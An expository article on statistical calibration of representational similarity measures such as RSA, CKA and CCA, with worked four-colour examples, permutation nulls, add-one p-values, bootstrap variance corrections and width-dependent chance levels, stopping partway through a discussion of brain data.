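# Calibrating representational similarity scores: nulls, baselines and noise ceilings

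## Similarity scores and the claims about content that rest on them

A representational similarity score measures how similarly two systems arrange the same stimuli, which may be images, sentences or single words. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, a network and a brain region, or a network and an independently described domain, such as the space of colours. Each stimulus evokes a pattern of activity, which in a network is a list of numbers, one for each unit in some layer, and in a brain is a list of firing rates or scanner readings. The score reduces the two sets of patterns to a single number, usually between 0 and 1.

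Researchers use similarity scores to compare species, to choose among models of the visual system, and to test whether two training runs produce similar representations. They often also conclude from a high score that a network represents something, such as objects, grammar or colour. This conclusion is a content claim, meaning a claim that a system's internal states represent a given domain or feature and don't merely correlate with it. The score itself measures only geometric similarity. How high it must be, and compared with what, to support a content claim at all is mostly a statistical question, but partly a philosophical one.

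### Second-order resemblance, from psychology to networks and brains

The relations among internal states can match the relations among the things they represent, even though the states can't look like those things the way a portrait looks like its sitter. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed this in 1970. They argued that the state for a square need not be square, but should be nearer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash. In their experiment, people judged how alike pairs of American states are in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgments nearly coincided. Shepard and Chipman called a match between relations second-order isomorphism, but second-order resemblance is the safer name because real matches come in degrees. The term also covers a match between the relations among one system's states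 and the relations among another's.

A dispute among philosophers led to this being measured in networks. Paul Churchland had argued that patterns of activity lying close together in a neural network's activity space have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody can say whether two people's concepts occupy the same position without first knowing that the two spaces have the same dimensions, and that matching dimensions is the old problem of matching meanings. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed avoiding the need to match dimensions by computing the distance between every two points within each network's space, then correlating the two lists of distances. The axes need not correspond or even be equal in number. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either set of points does not change the correlation.

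Laakso and Cottrell tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample began as a spectrophotometer reading (the intensity of the light at a series of wavelengths), reduced to twelve numbers. They encoded the samples in four input formats, which they likened to the sense organs of different species, and trained five networks on each format, all with three hidden units. The hidden layers of networks that shared a format correlated above 0.87. Between networks with different formats, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the four formats and somewhat lower for the fourth, which only numbered the samples in order.

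On Churchland's theory, meaning consists entirely in proximity, so two states mean the same thing exactly when they stand at the same distances from the states around them. If so, a high correlation counts as sameness of content without further argument. Anyone who doubts the theory needs another argument to get from the correlation to sameness of content. Many researchers who don't hold the theory now use the measurement.

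Neuroscientists wanted the same device because nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which neuron, and an exact pairing of neurons probably does not exist even between two members of one species. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini, proposed a way around this correspondence problem. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) records the distances between a system's responses to every pair of stimuli in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), then compares two systems by correlating their RDMs. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, traces the method back to Shepard and Chipman and to a longer paper that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000. Intuitively, he explains, the method compares the information that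 two systems carry rather than their patterns of activity.

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) is an early, prominent example. Monkeys and humans saw the same images of real-world objects, and the study compared responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The monkey data came from electrodes in single cells and the human data from fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue, so no unit-by-unit comparison was possible. The RDMs still correlated, and the objects fell into matching categories in both species. But human faces were easier to tell apart in the human data, and monkey and ape faces were easier to tell apart in the monkey data. Several computational models of vision accounted poorly for either species.

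An RDM can come from sources other than a brain or a network. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) points out that people's similarity judgments, their reaction times or their errors in confusing one object with another can fill the table equally well. A hypothesis can also fill it, for instance that all animals should lie close together. This lets a researcher compare a network with a domain.

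### Two dissimilarity tables and their correlation

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) divides representational similarity analysis (RSA) into three steps: estimate the representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), score how well each model's RDM predicts the measured one, and test the models statistically against each other. An invented example with four stimuli illustrates the first two steps.

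Let the stimuli be a red, an orange, a green and a blue light. One system is a network with two units, whose activities are (0, 0) for red, (0, 3) for orange, (4, 3) for green and (4, 0) for blue. Those four points form a rectangle, which will do as a crude colour circle. The other system is a meter that reports one number, the wavelength of the light: 640, 590, 530 and 480 nanometres. The distances between the network's responses are these:

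| Network | red | orange | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| orange | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| green | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| blue | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

And these are the distances between the meter's readings:

| Meter | red | orange | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| orange | 50 | 0 | 60 | 110 |
| green | 110 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| blue | 160 | 110 | 50 | 0 |

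Each table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the six numbers above the diagonal are needed. Read row by row, they are 3, 5, 4, 4, 5, 3 for the network and 50, 110, 160, 60, 110, 50 for the meter. The averages are 4 and 90, and subtracting them leaves (−1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) and (−40, 20, 70, −30, 20, −40). Multiplying these two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 40 + 20 + 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 120. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, √4 and √9,800, gives 120 / (2 × 99), or 0.61.

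That is the ordinary Pearson correlation. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the rank order of the distances, because researchers rarely have reason to expect distances in scanner data to be proportional to distances in a model. Spearman's coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 0.74 for the same two tables. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, which they recommend when a model predicts ties, counts the pairs of distances that both tables put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 0.53 for these tables. The network's table contains ties, so it would score only 0.80 even against an exact copy of itself. The raw score, before it is compared with anything else, therefore depends on the choice of coefficient, which has nothing to do with either system.

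### Four scores that work on the activity patterns

Several popular scores are computed directly from the response patterns. The matrix $X$ contains the first system's responses, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and $Y$ contains the second system's responses to the same $n$ stimuli. Both matrices are centered by subtracting each column's mean. The first three definitions follow *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), which defines CKA and CCA as dissimilarities, equal to one minus the scores given below.

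Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^{2}}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In plain terms: for each system, make a table of the inner products between every two stimuli's patterns (large when two patterns point the same way), and measure how well the two tables line up, from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale, and directions in which the activity varies only a little hardly affect it.

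Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first system's units and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together across the stimuli as closely as possible. Then it looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the ones before, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\;Yb_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

with $p$ the number of pairs. The variant PWCCA replaces the plain average by a weighted one, $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i/\sum_i\alpha_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when the $i$-th weighted sum accounts for much of the first system's activity; formally, it is the sum of the absolute inner products between $Xa_i$ and the columns of $X$. CCA ignores every invertible linear change of a representation, so that stretching one axis a thousandfold makes no difference to it.

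The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^{2}=\|X\|_F^{2}+\|Y\|_F^{2}-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. (Strictly, this is the squared distance.) Picture two clouds of points: turn and flip the first until it lies over the second as well as it can, then add up the squared gaps. Small values mean a close match, and if both clouds first have their size set to 1, the result lies between 0 and 2. The distance ignores rotation and reflection and, after that resizing, overall scale.

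Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i\cap B_i|$$

where $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ stimuli closest to stimulus $i$ in the first system, and $B_i$ is the same set for the second. It is the average share of its $k$ nearest neighbours that a stimulus keeps from one system to the other. It ignores all distances as such, and everything outside the neighbour lists.

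For the network and the meter the scores work out as follows.

| Measure | Network against meter | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of RDMs | 0.61 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation of RDMs | 0.74 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.72 | 1 |
| CCA | 0.91 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (size set to 1) | 0.54 | 0 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

With k = 1, the meter and the network match perfectly because red and orange are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are green and blue. The CCA score is high because the network's first unit separates red and orange from green and blue, roughly as wavelength does, and CCA can ignore the second unit by giving it a weight of zero. These scores are all correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a reader given only "0.7 similarity" can't tell which was measured.

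The list is also incomplete. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, test 24 measures on a common benchmark and stress that no general ground truth exists for them to match. Two models can differ in accuracy, robustness, the features they rely on or their training data, and a measure may detect one difference and miss another. The measures also give conflicting results on real networks.

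### Four claims that people draw from a high score

Suppose the similarities between a language model's internal states for colour words correlate at 0.6 with people's judgments of how alike the colours are. Someone who reports this might be making any of four increasingly strong claims.

1. The two systems are related at all. The model's arrangement of the colour words agrees with the human one better than a random reassignment of the words would.
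2. Training produced the relation. The model got the agreement by learning from text, and would not have shown it with random weights.
3. One system has the structure of the other, or of a domain. The states for colour words lie in something like the shape of colour space, with the hues closing into a circle.
4. The system represents the domain. The states are about colours.

These claims are ordered from least to most ambitious, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the less ambitious ones. For example, an untrained network could have the structure of a domain just because the inputs had that structure and random weights preserved it. Evidence for a weaker claim is often presented as evidence for a stronger one, which is easy to miss because the same number is used to support both. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues suggest that a related mistake, wrongly inferring mechanism from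 RSA scores, could have produced the contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate vision.

### Why a raw score of 0.6 settles none of them

The network and the meter scored 0.61. The correlation would still be 0.61 if two of the meter's readings were swapped, so that green got 480 nanometres and blue got 530. Of the 24 ways to assign the four readings to the four colours, eight give exactly this score and none gives a higher one. A score that one random assignment in three would equal is no evidence that the systems are related. With many stimuli, the same 0.6 could be overwhelming evidence. Laakso and Cottrell's 627 colour samples, for example, yield 196,251 distances. But each sample enters into 626 of those distances, so they are not independent observations, and a textbook significance table for correlations does not apply. A reader first needs to know the chance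 level, which is the expected score of two unrelated representations and is often not zero.

A high similarity score doesn't show that training produced the match, since the meter reached 0.61 without learning anything. Laakso and Cottrell's study contains a real case of the same kind. Before training any networks, they correlated the input formats, which were different ways of writing down the same measurements. They expected low values, but the binary format correlated at about 0.6 with the decimal format, which correlated at nearly 1 with a third. When the hidden layers of the trained networks then agree above 0.8, much of that agreement may have come from the input data.

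The numbering format gives better evidence that training produces the similarity. It was almost uncorrelated with the other formats at the input, but the networks trained on it still correlated with the rest, though less strongly. This evidence is imperfect because the samples were in order of colour, so their numbers carried some information about the categories. A more general way to address the problem is to use a baseline, which is the score of a comparison system that lacks the factor being tested, most often the same network with random, untrained weights.

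The correlation of 0.61 doesn't establish the claim about structure either. The network arranges the four colours in a loop, while the meter arranges them on a line. Red and blue are the farthest pair in the meter but only a middling distance apart in the network. A claim about the structure of colour should be right about whether the hues close into a circle, and two representations can correlate at 0.61 while differing on this. A score can also make a model look worse than it is. Brain recordings and human judgments are noisy, so even a flawless model might score only 0.6 against them. The noise ceiling is the score that the true model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data. It shows how much of the gap between 0.6 and 1 is due to the model's errors rather than to noise.

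The remaining claim is that the system represents the domain. An RSA score is the same in both directions, but representation is not, since a map represents a town without the town representing the map. The hidden layers of two of Laakso and Cottrell's networks correlate above 0.87, yet neither is about the other. Both may well be about colour, but unless Churchland's theory is right, something besides their agreement must make them so. Many philosophers look for it in what causes the states or in how the system uses them, and no score measures either directly. The nearest thing in the statistical literature is a functional test of the measure, which Ding and colleagues built to check whether a score changes when a change to a representation alters what the network can do, and stays the same when it does not.

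## Permutation tests: is the match better than a random pairing?

A permutation test compares two systems' raw score with the scores they get after shuffling which response belongs to which stimulus. For the network and the meter, the 24 possible pairings give scores of 0.61, 0 and −0.61, eight times each. The distribution of these 24 scores is called the permutation null.

The general procedure has five steps:

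1. Score the two systems with every stimulus correctly paired.
2. Leave the first system's responses alone and deal out the second system's responses to the stimuli at random. Each response pattern stays whole and only its label changes.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat the shuffling, a few hundred times or a few thousand.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

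The count gives the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high if the two systems' responses are unrelated (the null hypothesis). Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. The test uses responses already collected in the experiment, so it doesn't require retraining a network.

The procedure works for any similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses it with CKA, CCA, Procrustes distance, mKNN and RSA, keeping the matrix $X$ fixed and shuffling the rows of $Y$. Some of these scores average well above zero after shuffling, so zero is the wrong baseline for a raw score.

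### Why rows and columns move together

The biostatistician Nathan Mantel published the version of this test for distance tables in 1967, to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. As *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes, he multiplied the two tables entry by entry and added up the products, then shuffled the items behind one table, recomputed its distances and took the sum again. Shuffling doesn't change the numbers in a table, only their positions, so this sum ranks the pairings in the same order as the Pearson correlation and gives the same p-value. For the network and the meter, correlations of 0.61, 0 and −0.61 correspond to sums of 2,280, 2,160 and 2,040.

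Swapping the readings for green and blue means swapping both their rows and their columns in the RDM. Swapping only the rows would make the distance from red to green differ from the distance from green to red.

A more tempting error is to shuffle the distances above the diagonal as a plain list. Of the 720 orderings of the six distances between four colours, 64 correlate with the other table at 0.61 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.09 instead of the correct 8/24, or 0.33. Some orderings reach 0.86, a score that no reassignment of the four readings can produce. Many of them describe impossible arrangements, such as one where red and orange are 160 nanometres apart but both are 50 nanometres from green.

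This error makes the null too narrow. Relabelling one stimulus among $n$ changes up to $n-1$ distances together, so correlations between RDMs usually vary more from shuffle to shuffle than correlations between lists of independent numbers. The error gets worse as the stimulus set grows. Treating the distances among Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples as independent would make any correlation above about 0.004 count as significant at the 5% level.

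### The add-one p-value

If $m$ shuffles produce $b$ scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The 1 added to both $b$ and $m$ counts the real pairing. Under the null hypothesis, the real pairing is no different from the shuffled ones, so its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the $m+1$. The chance that it lands in the top $b+1$ is therefore $(b+1)/(m+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this correction, which includes the unshuffled arrangement among the random ones, makes the test exact under certain conditions.

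Five stimuli allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements, of which one is real and 119 are shuffled. If two of the 119 score at least as high as the real one, p is 3/120, or 0.025. If none does, p is 1/120, or about 0.008, which is the lowest possible value however well the systems match.

Symmetry can raise this floor a lot. Suppose one of the systems spaces five hues evenly around a circle. There are ten ways to turn or flip the circle, counting the one that moves nothing, and all of them leave every distance in its table unchanged. Even a perfect match then ties with nine shuffled arrangements, so p is 10/120, or 0.083, and the experiment can never reach significance. Seven evenly spaced hues would be enough, because the floor drops to 14/5,040, or about 0.003. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven stimuli for the simpler reason that six allow only 720 arrangements, though their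 toolbox requires at least 20 to run the test.

Twenty stimuli allow more than two quintillion arrangements, so researchers draw a random sample of them. If $b$ of the $m$ sampled arrangements beat the real one, many researchers report $b/m$ as the p-value because it estimates the share of all arrangements that would. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The excess shrinks with more shuffles but becomes serious again when a study runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing.

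Comparing every layer of one 32-layer network with every layer of another takes 1,024 tests. With 1,000 shuffles per test, the wrong formula gives a p-value of zero to about one pair of unrelated layers on average. The right formula can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, which is too high to pass a standard Bonferroni correction. That correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold is about 0.00005, and reaching it takes more than 20,000 shuffles per test.

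The add-one formula slightly overstates the p-value, which is the safe direction to err, when the random draws can repeat, as they usually can. This is because the real arrangement may then appear among the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth put the overstatement at about 2% of a p-value of 0.05 when the score can take 1,000 other values. It matters more for very small stimulus sets, but there a researcher can test every arrangement instead of drawing at random.

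### Exchangeability, and stimuli that come in sequences or groups

The argument from ranks needs an assumption. If the two systems are unrelated, the real pairing must be statistically indistinguishable from a shuffled one. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and Gröger and colleagues write it as

$$P_{H_0}(X,Y)=P_{H_0}(X,\pi(Y))\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi$$

where $H_0$ is the null hypothesis and $\pi(Y)$ is $Y$ with its rows reordered. Photographs drawn independently from one large collection satisfy it. Successive frames of a film do not, and neither do measurements from neighbouring places.

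Guillot and Rousset measured how often Mantel's test gives false positives on spatial data. They simulated pairs of quantities that varied smoothly across a map, like temperature and the frequency of a gene, and generated the two independently, so that every significant result was a false positive. They sampled both at 50 sites and ran the test with 10,000 shuffles. When the quantities had no spatial smoothness, the test worked properly. At the strongest smoothness they tried, the error rate was between 25% and 40% instead of the intended 5%. Sampling more sites raised it further, to as much as 55% at 200 sites. They also ran a simulation with the site positions, elevations and spatial smoothness from a real study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, and the error rate was 27.5%.

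These false positives arise because both quantities vary smoothly over space, so neighbouring sites have similar values of each. Small distances in one table therefore tend to coincide with small distances in the other. Shuffling one quantity destroys its smoothness as well as the pairing, so the null compares a smooth quantity with a jumbled one, and its scores vary too little. Ecologists often try to correct for this with a partial Mantel test, which first removes the part of each table that geographical distance predicts linearly. Guillot and Rousset found that this barely helps, because most of the smoothness remains.

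Some of the confusion arises because Mantel never stated the null hypothesis explicitly. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) quotes a textbook version, in which the distances in one table are unrelated to the corresponding distances in the other. When both quantities vary smoothly across the map, that smoothness alone can produce a small p-value. Guillot and Rousset conclude that the test is safe for two random quantities if both have stable statistics across the map and at least one of them does not vary smoothly.

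The same thing can happen when a network processes a film. The network's activity and the reading of a thermometer in the next room both change little from one frame to the next. Frames close together in time will therefore be close in both tables, and a test that shuffles the frames freely may well indicate that the network and the thermometer are related.

Gröger and colleagues accept that grouped or clustered samples need restricted permutations, which break the pairing but preserve the dependence among the stimuli. For a film, a researcher can shift one system's sequence forward by a random number of frames and move the frames that run past the end to the beginning. This keeps neighbouring frames together, except where the film's end meets its beginning, and is a reasonable approximation if the film's statistics stay roughly constant. For photographs grouped by object, the researcher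 can exchange whole groups to test whether the systems arrange the objects alike, or shuffle only within each group to test whether their arrangements match in any finer detail.

Restricting the permutations reduces the number of possible arrangements. Five hundred photographs of five objects form only five groups, which have 120 possible orders. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/120 again, and adding more photographs of the same objects does not lower it.

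### New stimuli and new subjects

Suppose a network's RDM matches brain recordings from 15 people who saw 40 photographs, with a permutation p-value of 0.001. The match is then very unlikely to be due to chance pairing. But shuffling gives no margin of error for how much the score would change with another 40 photographs or another 15 people.

Nili and colleagues say that the test applies only to the subjects in the experiment, not to the population they come from. They expect this to make it more powerful, and it works even with a single subject. For conclusions about people in general, they prefer a signed-rank test, which takes one correlation per subject and checks whether the correlations are consistently above zero. They also warn against using shuffles to choose between two models. Shuffling simulates the null hypothesis that a model is unrelated to the brain, but comparing two models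 requires the null hypothesis that both are equally related to it. Two models with p-values of 0.001 and 0.2 may therefore not differ reliably.

The choice of stimuli matters at least as much as the choice of subjects. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments on smaller samples of those stimuli. In any sample, one model performs slightly better by chance. Tests that allowed only for variation between subjects produced false positives from this chance difference, and the false-positive rate rose as subjects were added, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. Adding subjects averages out the differences between people but not the chance difference between the models, because every subject saw the same stimuli.

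Schütt and colleagues' solution is a two-factor bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates repeating an experiment by sampling from the existing data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others drop out. Recomputing the score on thousands of these samples shows how much it varies. The two-factor version resamples both subjects and stimuli. Schütt and colleagues leave out the distance between a repeated stimulus and its copy, because it is zero in every table and would inflate every model's score.

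The naive form of this procedure exaggerates the uncertainty. If the experiment really were repeated with new people and new stimuli, the variance of the score would have three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}}\approx\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The last part covers measurement noise and any peculiar reactions of particular people to particular stimuli. Every data point carries some of this noise. Redrawing only the subjects redraws their noise too, so a bootstrap over subjects estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. A bootstrap over stimuli likewise estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Redrawing both at once brings in the noise by each of these routes and once more through their combination:

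$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}\approx\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}+3\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Schütt and colleagues therefore run all three bootstraps and combine them so that the surplus cancels:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

For example, suppose the true variances, in units of 0.0001, are 1 for subjects, 4 for stimuli and 5 for noise, for a total of 10. The bootstrap over subjects gives 6, the one over stimuli gives 9, and the naive version gives 20, twice the true total. The corrected value is 2 × (6 + 9) − 20 = 10. A score of 0.08 is then 2.5 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.8 under the naive calculation. With 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, only the corrected result is significant at the two-sided 5% level.

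That formula is for large samples. With $N_s$ subjects and $N_c$ stimuli, the exact version is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{N_s}{N_s-1}\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\frac{N_c}{N_c-1}\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}-\frac{N_sN_c}{(N_s-1)(N_c-1)}\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}\right)$$

Subtracting estimates can produce absurd values, even negative ones, so Schütt and colleagues keep the result at least as large as both single-factor estimates and no larger than the naive one. In their simulations, the corrected variance was accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. But it applies only to new stimuli of the kind the experimenter sampled, so a study that used forty photographs of animals can't support conclusions about tools.

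A reviewer for *eLife* questioned using this variance to test a score against zero. The test assumes that scores scatter symmetrically around zero when there is no relation, and the reviewer saw no reason to expect a truly negative similarity. Schütt and colleagues replied that RDM correlations can be reliably negative. Reversing the sign of every distance in an RDM and adding a large enough constant to each gives a valid RDM that correlates with the original at −1.

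### What a small p-value supports

Two systems that respond to the same inputs will almost always beat the permutation null if the stimulus set is large enough. They would be unrelated only if they responded to aspects of the stimuli that vary independently, as when one system registers only the colour of a shape, the other registers only its position, and the experimenter has combined colours and positions at random. The features of natural stimuli seldom vary so independently. Schütt and colleagues observe that RDM correlations tend to be positive even between very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them. They write that, for two visual systems, a significant result requires only some shared information about the images.

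Nili and colleagues illustrated this with simulated noisy brain data from 12 subjects for 92 images. They tested candidate RDMs, including ones based on simple image features, category schemes and real recordings from a monkey. All but one were significantly related to the simulated data, several with very small correlations. They call explaining some of the variance "a very low bar" for a model of the brain.

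The p-value also depends on both the strength of the match and the amount of data. A weak relation tested on a thousand stimuli can easily have a smaller p-value than a strong one tested on ten, so a p-value of 0.0001 does not necessarily mean a closer resemblance than one of 0.01.

A tiny p-value for the language model whose states for colour words correlate at 0.6 with people's judgments of the colours would show that the two systems are related, which is the weakest claim someone might want to make. But rare colour words such as "mauve" and "taupe" often name muted colours. A model that arranged the words purely by how common they are would put many of the muted colours together, as people do, and might pass the test while holding no information about hue. As for what the states represent, the p-value supports only the weak claim that they carry information about something that varies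 with colour.

Schütt and colleagues treat the permutation test as secondary to comparing models with each other and with the noise ceiling, though they told their reviewers that researchers use it often and sensibly. The test is still necessary because every stronger claim based on a score requires that the score depend on the correct pairing. If random pairings often score as high, the score is no evidence that training produced the match or that the systems share a structure, and it can't show what the states are about.

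However, failing the test is weak evidence that no relation exists. With four colours, even an exact copy of the network would have failed, because the symmetry of its rectangle keeps the p-value at 1/6 or above. A failure is evidence against a relation only if the chosen score can detect that kind of relation and the experiment had enough stimuli.

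## Chance levels that grow with network size, and calibrated scores

Linear CKA between the four-colour network and the wavelength meter is 0.72. Its average over all 24 ways of pairing the readings with the colours is 0.45, so well over half of the score would remain if the two systems were unrelated. This doesn't affect a permutation test, which uses only the rank of the real score among the shuffled ones. But anyone who interprets the score itself, or compares the scores of different networks, has to know the chance level, which for several popular measures rises with the number of units in a network.

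### Why unrelated wide networks look alike

Suppose two systems with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units respond independently to $n$ stimuli. Suppose also that their features are isotropic, meaning that every unit has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other units of its own system. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. Each true covariance is zero, but the covariance measured on $n$ stimuli scatters around zero with variance $1/(n-1)$. Squaring removes the signs, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. There are $d_xd_y$ pairs of units, and Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected total is

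$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},\qquad \tilde C=\frac{X^{\top}Y}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA contains the same kind of sum within each system. A system with $d$ units has $d$ variances close to 1, whose squares average $1+2/(n-1)$ if the features are Gaussian. It also has $d(d-1)$ covariances between different units, whose squares again average $1/(n-1)$. Together these come to $d(n+d)/(n-1)$. For two systems of equal width, dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

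$$\text{chance level of CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a nearly identical approximation from older work on matrix correlations:

$$\frac{d_xd_y}{\sqrt{(d_x^2+(n+1)d_x)(d_y^2+(n+1)d_y)}}$$

With equal widths this reduces to $d/(n+d+1)$, so two unrelated networks with 1,000 units each, compared on 1,000 stimuli, score 1,000/2,001, or 0.50. Other sizes give these chance levels:

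| | 1,000 stimuli | 10,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, 100 units each | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CKA, 1,000 units each | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| CKA, 4,096 units each | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| CKA, 10,000 units each | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| mKNN with k = 10, any width | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Geometrically, too, when isotropic units far outnumber the stimuli, the response patterns are about equally long and nearly at right angles to each other. Each system's table of inner products then has about the same large number along the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else. Any two very wide systems of this kind therefore have almost the same table, whatever they respond to.

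The same inflation affects systems that really are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations whose true CKA, with unlimited stimuli, is a fixed number below 1. If the number of stimuli stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA tends to 1 whatever its true value.

Real networks aren't isotropic. Most of their activity usually varies along a few directions, which lowers the chance level, sometimes by a lot. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles for any two representations:

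$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal direction. The participation ratio PR is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the activity lies along a single direction, and it equals the number of directions if they all carry the same variance. The four-colour network has two directions with variances in the ratio 16 to 9, so its participation ratio is 25²/(16² + 9²), or 1.85, and the meter's is 1. The chance level is therefore √1.85/3, or 0.45, the same value we got from the 24 pairings.

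So the number of units is only a rough guide to the chance level. Two networks of the same width can have very different chance levels, and so can two layers of one network.

### Chance levels of the other measures

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, has the same chance level at any network width. After shuffling, the $k$ neighbours of a stimulus in one system are a random draw from the $n-1$ other stimuli, so each has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the other system. This probability is the chance level. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The researcher also chooses $k$ and can hold it constant across a study, whereas the architecture fixes the width.

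The chance level isn't always small, though. With four colours and k = 2 it is 2/3, so the overlap of 0.75 between the network and the meter was barely above chance. With k = 1 it is 1/3, and the overlap was perfect.

RSA averages zero under shuffling because a correlation subtracts the mean distance from both tables. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it stayed near zero at every width they tested. Procrustes similarity drifted upwards, much as CKA did. The CCA family has a different problem, because once a system has as many independent units as there are stimuli, some weighted sum of the units can reproduce any pattern across the stimuli. In the same simulations, the PWCCA score of unrelated systems approached 1 at about that width.

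### What a raw score does with brain data

Brain studies usually have few stimuli and many measurements, which is where CKA's chance level is highest. Murphy and colleagues first showed the effect on pure noise. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 1,024 rows, whose widths ran from 10 columns to about 250,000. By the approximation above, the score should climb from 0.07 to 0.71 with no relation between the tables. (It can't go higher while one of the tables stays at 1,024 columns.)

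They then compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. Three people provided fMRI data for 720 images, and three provided MEG data for 1,854 images. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Murphy and colleagues computed CKA between every layer and the real recordings, the same recordings with the images shuffled, and random numbers.

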